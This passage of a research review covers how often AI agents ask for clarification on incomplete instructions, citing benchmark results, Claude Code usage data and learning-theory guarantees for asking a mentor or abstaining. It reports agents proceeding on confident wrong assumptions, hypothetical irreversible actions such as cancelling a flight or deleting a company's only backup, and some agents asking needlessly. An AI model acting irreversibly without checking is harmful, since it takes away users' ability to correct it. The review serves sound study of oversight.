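| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The program scored agents on constraints they had not been told. The zero in the last row means that no agent satisfied those constraints, by luck or general caution, while finishing the job. It doesn't show that agents failed to ask about them, because asking could not have raised the success rate. The agents' questions received no reply, and an agent that stopped to wait for one had not completed the task.

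Huang and colleagues also estimated how much success rates would have risen if agents' requests for clarification had been answered. For each run in which an agent asked, they substituted the same system's average result with complete instructions. When constraints were missing, this raised success from zero to only 3.2%. Agents with complete instructions succeed 76.5% of the time, so they must have asked in only about 4% of these runs (3.2/76.5), if the tasks they asked about were of typical difficulty. When the goal was missing, the estimated gain was 24.1 points, which by the same calculation means they asked in at least 30% of runs. So agents asked far more often when they didn't know what to produce than when they knew what to produce but not which ways of producing it were forbidden.

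It is harder to say whether the agents should have asked about the missing constraints. Some of the tools gave access to protected information such as credentials, and a careful contractor might have checked before using them. But when nothing in a request hints at a restriction, a person would often go ahead too, and an agent that asked about every conceivable rule would be too tiresome to use. The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test because it gives the agent something to notice. Agents complied in fewer than half of those runs, and the estimated gain from their questions was again only about three points.

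How often an agent asked for clarification depended heavily on the harness and less on the model. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. A developer may thus be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining the model. The developer would have to test the change with each model, because moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on incomplete instructions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

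Tests with complete instructions are also a poor guide to which model will do best with incomplete ones. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates when the instructions were complete and the lowest average success rates when they were not.

### How often agents ask when somebody will answer

Agents might have more reason to ask if they have an obvious way to do it and someone replies. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knows the missing details. They made 285 incomplete tasks by deleting information from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (using many online tools), TheAgentCompany (office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code). Agents then attempted each incomplete task several times, to test whether the deletion made them fail always, sometimes or never. This is a better check than asking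 a person whether the wording seems vague, because agents can often find a missing detail for themselves.

The table gives the share of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

| Model | Online tools | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
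| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Asking helped most on the tasks with online tools. On these, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete tasks in at least one of three attempts when it couldn't ask, and 78% when it could. On code repair, GPT-5.2 gained the most from asking, rising from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom asked, stayed at 79%. But GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to. Agents always failed without the missing detail on only 31 of the 100 code tasks, and Pu and colleagues' judge model flagged needless questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything.

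A short note at the end of the system prompt changed how often an agent asked questions. On the tasks with online tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions in 300 runs when told that the user was very busy, and the replies improved its average progress on the tasks by 16.7 percentage points. With the original prompt, it asked 186 questions and the improvement was 23.3 points. When told that the user was sitting there waiting to answer, it asked 266 and the improvement was 25.6 points. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added 2.3. A developer who can estimate how much an interruption burdens the user could use figures like these to choose the prompt, although a real user may not answer as reliably as the simulated one.

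Agents also seem better at asking about a missing detail than about a vague one. Pu and colleagues noticed that wording such as "the file" often led agents to confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail might let them recognise that it was missing. Huang and colleagues' results for goals suggest the same. Agents did worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, but once the estimated benefit of their questions was included, they did better with the missing goal (36.6% success against 31.6%). If the agent can ask questions, a user may therefore be worse off giving a vague detail than leaving it out.

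### When the answer arrives

A reply is worth less once the agent has built on a wrong guess. If an agent has already spent 30 steps on a table for the calendar quarter, learning that the user meant the financial quarter no longer saves that work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* expresses this as a limit on the value of a reply that comes at time t:

V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t))

V(0) is what the reply would have been worth at the start, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail. Suppose a reply at the start would have raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points. If half of the actions since then depended on the detail, a reply now would raise it by at most 20 points. This limit assumes the agent can't undo those actions.

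To measure the effect, the researchers stopped agents from asking questions on 84 of the LHAW tasks and gave them the missing information at set points, measured as a share of the number of actions the task normally takes with full instructions. The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts when the missing detail was the goal or an input, such as which data source to use.

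| Missing detail | Never told | Told at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, online tools | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, online tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On the tasks with online tools, information about the goal lost most of its value between the 10% and 30% marks. The paper's results do not support, as a general rule, the claim in its abstract that clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. On code repair, agents did considerably better when given the missing information at the 90% mark than when never given it, probably because they can rewrite code they have already written. Performance fell clearly below the "never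 told" figure only for missing inputs on the tasks with online tools, and each row of results covers just 18 to 28 combinations of task and model.

In a separate test with office tasks, three of these models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the tasks with online tools, asking about a missing goal halfway through would have been too late to help much.

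Pu and colleagues measured far higher rates (87%, 79% and 32%) for the same three models on tasks from the same office benchmark. The two studies used different selections of tasks and may have described the question tool differently. The ask rate evidently depends on the model, the harness, the prompt and the task together, so a single ask rate for GPT-5.2 means little. In both studies, though, GPT-5.2 asked most often and Gemini 3 Flash least.

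### Research reports that answer a broader question

Some agents change nothing in the world but still work for a long time based on their interpretation of a request. For example, a deep-research agent searches the web and writes a report with citations, and the user may not find out that it misunderstood the question until the report is finished.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected 176 cases in which junior researchers reworded a question to such an agent and added something they had at first left out. They added the scope, such as a time period or a group of patients, in 45% of cases, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks and sorted the agents' responses by whether they asked the user, stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing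 a gap. These are the results on one benchmark, ResearchQA, with all three kinds of detail removed. The scores measure how much of the original question's requirements the report covered, up to a maximum of 1.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing | Score, full question | Score, vague question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
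| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The citations were no less accurate when the question was vague, so a user who checked them would not have noticed a problem. In one example, the full question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

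As in AM-Bench, the scoring criteria include details the agents never received. A question about an inhaled drug for bleeding is reasonable as it stands, and so is a report on the drug's main uses. The drop in scores measures what the user loses by leaving the detail out, which is only partly the agent's fault. The public version of DR Tulu that the junior researchers used doesn't support a second turn either, so asking a question would have ended the exchange. Wen and colleagues did not test the closed commercial research products, which may ask more.

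In three of the four conditions, reports lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it didn't notice that anything was missing. This may be because agents tend to notice the worst gaps, where any assumption is likely to be wrong. Stating the assumption still lets the user see why the report missed the point, but only after the agent has written it. For a task this long, it would be better to send the user the assumption before starting the search.

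### Agents in everyday use

All of these experiments use invented gaps and either simulated users or none. Developers can also study real sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

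When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for the stops, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 35% offered the user a choice between approaches, 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 12% were to obtain passwords or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. A deployed agent does stop, then, and Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. But Anthropic acknowledges that the data don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments. The benchmarks measure how often an agent fails to ask when it should, and nobody knows in how many of the other sessions that happened.

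Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, appear to be uncommon. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Claude judged 0.8% to be irreversible. But agents make many calls in one task. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, about a third of tasks with 50 calls would include at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, where the risk per task is higher.

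Human approval of each step is a limited safeguard. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Users also often let Claude Code run without any approvals, in about 20% of sessions for new users and more than 40% for those with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they are still paying attention. Interrupting can stop an agent that has started editing the wrong file, but it is too late once the agent has cancelled a flight.

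## Guarantees for systems that may decline or ask

An agent that asks before cancelling a flight in each of 100 tests may still cancel one without asking the next time. Tests only estimate how often a system fails. MIRI wanted a proof that, after some period, the system would make no significant mistakes. Learning theorists have proved several guarantees for systems that may ask for help or decline to answer, but their assumptions are hard to satisfy with a language model.

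### A game that one wrong answer loses

MIRI's precedent was KWIK learning, which *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines as a kind of game. The learner starts with a set H of possible rules, and an opponent secretly picks one as the true rule. The opponent presents cases one at a time, and for each case the learner either gives an answer or replies "I don't know". The learner loses the whole game if any answer differs from the correct answer by more than a tolerance ε. If it replies "I don't know", it sees the correct answer and continues.

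The learner must win with probability at least 1 − δ and may reply "I don't know" only a fixed number of times. The opponent can choose any cases, so the guarantee holds under distribution shift.

If H is finite and the labels contain no errors, a simple elimination algorithm always wins.

1. Keep every rule that fits all the labels seen so far.
2. For a new case, work out the answer that each remaining rule gives.
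3. If the rules agree, give that answer.
4. If they disagree, reply "I don't know", look at the label and discard every rule that got it wrong.

The algorithm never discards the true rule, so if all the remaining rules agree on an answer, that answer must be right. Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, so the algorithm can give that response at most |H| − 1 times.

Suppose the tank classifier considers two rules, "Soviet tank" and "bright picture", and both fit the army's photographs. The two rules give the same answer for a Soviet tank in sunshine, so the classifier answers. They give different answers for an American tank in sunshine, so it asks for the label. The label "American" eliminates the brightness rule, and with only one rule left, the classifier never needs to ask again.

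With eight rules, the system asks for a label at most seven times. It reaches seven if the opponent keeps choosing pictures on which a single wrong rule disagrees with all the others, because each label then eliminates only one rule. If each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, three labels are enough.

Li and colleagues also give an example with infinitely many rules. A traveller knows three features of every road, and a road's cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. A road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3, and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1, so a road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2. The cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1) cannot yet be deduced. A learner that guessed that every weight is 1 would fit the data and predict a cost of 1, but the true cost is 0. It would then keep taking a route that costs 13 and never discover that another costs 12. A learner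 that recognises which costs it can deduce needs at most one label per feature.

### The cost of never being wrong

A learner that must never make a mistake may have to ask an enormous number of questions. Suppose a picture belongs to a category only if it has every feature on a secret list, drawn from n possible features. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and it will be wrong at most n + 1 times. A KWIK learner, which must ask instead of guessing, may need on the order of 2^(n/2) labels. With 40 features, that is about a million questions, compared with at most 41 mistakes for the learner that guesses.

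The learner needs more labels when they are unreliable. If people disagree about a picture, the learner has to estimate the probability that a person will give it a certain label, as if estimating the bias of a coin. Li and colleagues' method needs (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) labels to get within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ. Getting within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 labels for a single picture.

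The elimination algorithm also depends on the true rule being in H. Suppose the army cares about who is using a tank, and the Americans have captured a Soviet one. In sunshine, both of the classifier's rules give the label "Soviet", so it answers without asking and gets it wrong. MIRI's talk points out that it is unrealistic to assume H contains the true rule, because a learner's hypotheses have to fit inside the learner and the real world is too big to fit.

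Adding more rules makes it more likely that H contains the true one, but it also leads to more questions. A set of rules defined by just 100 yes-or-no settings has about 10³⁰ members, so a limit of |H| − 1 questions is useless. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016 that efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for simple sets, such as small finite ones and linear rules with few dimensions; neural networks belong to neither group.

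In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) drop the requirement that some rule fit the world exactly. They found that learning can then be substantially slower, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

MIRI's talk suggests another way to relax the assumption. The system spreads its belief over rules with a prior Q, which must satisfy Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f, where P is an unknown, better prior. If k is 100 and P gives a rule a probability of 10%, Q must give it at least 0.1%. The system can therefore badly underrate the right rule but can't exclude it. The talk reports early results suggesting that such a system can avoid catastrophic behaviour in some settings. Somebody still has to supply a prior that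 gives the intended rule enough weight, which was the difficulty with the tanks.

### Limiting the average error rate

Conformal prediction offers a weaker guarantee, a limit on the system's average error rate, and needs no list of rules. It relies on a calibration set, a collection of cases with known answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal prediction to decide when a language model should decline to answer.

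1. The model answers each of n calibration questions once at temperature 0, which gives the answer it would show a user, and ten more times at temperature 0.9.
2. The model judges how many of the ten extra answers match the first. This count is the question's score.
3. For each possible threshold, a program counts the wrong answers, k, that the model would give if it abstained on every question with a lower score.
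4. The program picks the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable rate of wrong answers.

The 1 added to the numerator treats the next question as if the model would get it wrong. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work with 99 calibration questions and a limit of 5%.

| Matches required | Answered | Wrong (k) | (k + 1)/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
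| 0 | 99 | 30 | 31% |
| 5 | 75 | 12 | 13% |
| 8 | 60 | 5 | 6% |
| 9 | 50 | 4 | 5% |
| 10 | 40 | 2 | 3% |

The program sets the threshold at nine matches, and the model abstains on about half of the questions. The 5% limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model doesn't answer. Of the 50 answers it gives, four are wrong, or 8%. The proof holds only if the error rate never rises as the threshold goes up. The share of given answers that are wrong can rise, because a higher threshold may remove a larger proportion of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

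The limit holds even when the score is bad, but the model then abstains more often. Suppose the model repeats the same wrong answer every time on six of the 99 questions. All six have ten matches, so any threshold that excludes them excludes everything, and the model has to abstain on every question. Semantic entropy misses such errors without any warning, but here the calibration set at least shows how common they are.

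Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with a Gemini Pro model on trivia and on puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. On the puzzles, they set a 10% limit on errors and used 3,200 calibration questions. With a version of the match count as the score, the model answered 8.2% of questions wrongly and abstained on 11.7%. With the probability of the answer's wording as the score, the error rate was similar, but the model abstained on about 23%. The two scores did about equally well on trivia, where answers are short.

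These error rates rely on a program that judged whether each answer was right, and on the puzzles its calibration allowed the true error rate to be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one. The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. A developer can ask for a limit that holds for 95% of calibration sets, but the simplest method adds a margin of √(ln 20/(2n)) to the measured error rate, where n is the number of calibration questions. With 99 questions that margin is 12 percentage points, so a 5% limit would again force the model to abstain on everything. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested less conservative versions, and with enough calibration data the best did about as well as the basic method.

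### Removing doubtful claims

A long answer can contain both true and false claims, and abstaining would discard the true ones. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that instead removes the least certain claims until the rest meet a factuality target.

1. A language model splits each calibration answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
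2. People check the claims. For each answer, the program records the highest score that any false claim received, or zero if every claim was true. Removing all claims up to that score would leave only true ones.
3. The program sorts these n numbers from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new question, the program removes every claim that scores at or below the threshold and joins the rest into an answer.

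Suppose there are nine calibration answers, the target is 80%, and the sorted numbers are 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.48, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth number, 0.70. A new answer claims that Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky (score 0.95), on a farm (0.80), in 1811 (0.60). The program removes the date, which is wrong, because its score is below the threshold, and keeps the other two claims.

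This works because the new answer also has a highest score among its false claims, although nobody knows what it is. If the ten questions come in random order, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so all the false claims are removed. The chance of this is therefore 80%, whatever model or confidence score the developer uses.

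With GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% on FActScore, a set of requests for biographies. The share rose from 78% to 93% on real Google queries and from 75% to 95% on maths problems. An empty answer counts as correct, so a system could reach any target by deleting every claim, but these answers kept most of their claims.

Deleting one step from a chain of reasoning can leave later steps unsupported, even if they are true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore filters the output so that the remaining claims are coherent as well as factual.

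### Why an average limit can permit a disaster

Both methods assume that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If a threshold is calibrated on trivia, its guarantee does not apply to medical questions. Taylor and colleagues consider exchangeability only slightly weaker than requiring that all cases come independently from the same source. The assumption fails when an opponent adapts to the system. It may also fail when the system is an agent, because an agent's actions affect which cases it meets next.

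Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies to the average over all requests, not to each one. For example, an assistant might handle 1,000 requests and correctly answer the 950 that are factual questions. In the other 50, it has to decide whether to delete a company's only backup, and it always decides wrongly. Its error rate is 5%, so it still meets a 95% accuracy target.

A stricter limit helps only if there is enough calibration data. With n calibration questions, the abstention rule can't guarantee a rate of wrong answers below 1/(n + 1), even if every answer the model gives to them is correct. A limit of one wrong answer in 10,000 therefore takes at least 9,999 calibration questions. No finite number is enough for a limit of zero, which is in effect what MIRI asked for.

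A developer could instead count a disastrous error as, for example, 1,000 ordinary ones. The proof still holds, but the 1 in the numerator becomes 1,000. To keep the weighted error rate below 0.05, the developer would need about 20,000 calibration questions even if the system made no errors on them. People would also have to know the right decision in each case and recognise which errors would be disastrous.

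### Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that has to learn while a single mistake could do irreparable harm. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The mentor might be a doctor supervising an AI doctor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances over all the steps. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. If the mentor's overall chance is 99% and the agent's is 96%, the regret is three percentage points.

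The researchers want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows. They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose situations fall into 10,000 groups, and knowing the right action in one group reveals nothing about the others. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most groups and is wrong about half the time. In their construction, each wrong action adds a risk of catastrophe of at most one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average. Over a million steps, half a million such errors leave the agent with about a four-in-a-million chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the mentor would have avoided with certainty.

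Plaut and colleagues make two main assumptions to get a positive result. The mentor's behaviour must belong to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how many different patterns a family of rules can fit. If only the VC dimension is finite, the opponent's exact choice of situations must also be partly random.

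The other assumption, local generalisation, is that advice from one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. The right-hand side is the distance between the two situations times a constant L. For example, a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray probably calls for much the same action as a 3.1-millimetre one.

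The algorithm gives each rule in the family a weight and lowers the weight of rules that disagree with the mentor. The agent usually acts on a rule chosen according to these weights, which limits how many mistakes it makes, and occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep the weights up to date. Before acting, it looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor recommended the same action, and asks the mentor if it finds none close enough. This check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

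This is closer to MIRI's "zero significant mistakes" than to zero mistakes. The agent still makes mistakes, but mostly in situations so close to familiar ones that they add little risk. Without local generalisation, any departure from the mentor's action might be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every one. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even if the mentor's rule comes from a family with finite VC dimension.

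*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do something useful, since an agent may avoid catastrophe by doing nothing. In a problem the researchers call "Heaven or Hell", one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying has no way to choose between them, but it could find out which is better by asking a mentor once. The researchers prove that over time the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero. The number of possible situations can be infinite, so the agent cannot ask about each one.

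How quickly the questions become rare depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The maximum number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper and as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 paper. The table shows these limits as shares of a million steps. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so the figures only show the trend.

| Dimensions (n) | Steps with a question, 2024 bound | Steps with a question, 2025 bound |
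|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

A language model represents each token with thousands of numbers. Unless a much shorter description captures what matters for safety, the bounds do not rule out an agent built on such a model asking at almost every step. The bound on regret also weakens as the number of dimensions grows. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the 2024 bound is about 7, ignoring constant factors, which is above the maximum possible regret of 1.

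These are worst-case limits for an agent that starts with no knowledge, and real agents might do much better. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of examples could improve the bounds significantly. Both papers offer proofs rather than experiments. The 2025 paper describes its algorithm as not ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, and building such a detector remains a major open problem. In the tank story, for example, if the system's measure of similarity depends mostly on brightness, a picture of an American tank in sunshine would count as very similar to the pictures of sunlit tanks that the mentor labelled "Soviet". The system would treat the picture as familiar and label the tank "Soviet" without asking.
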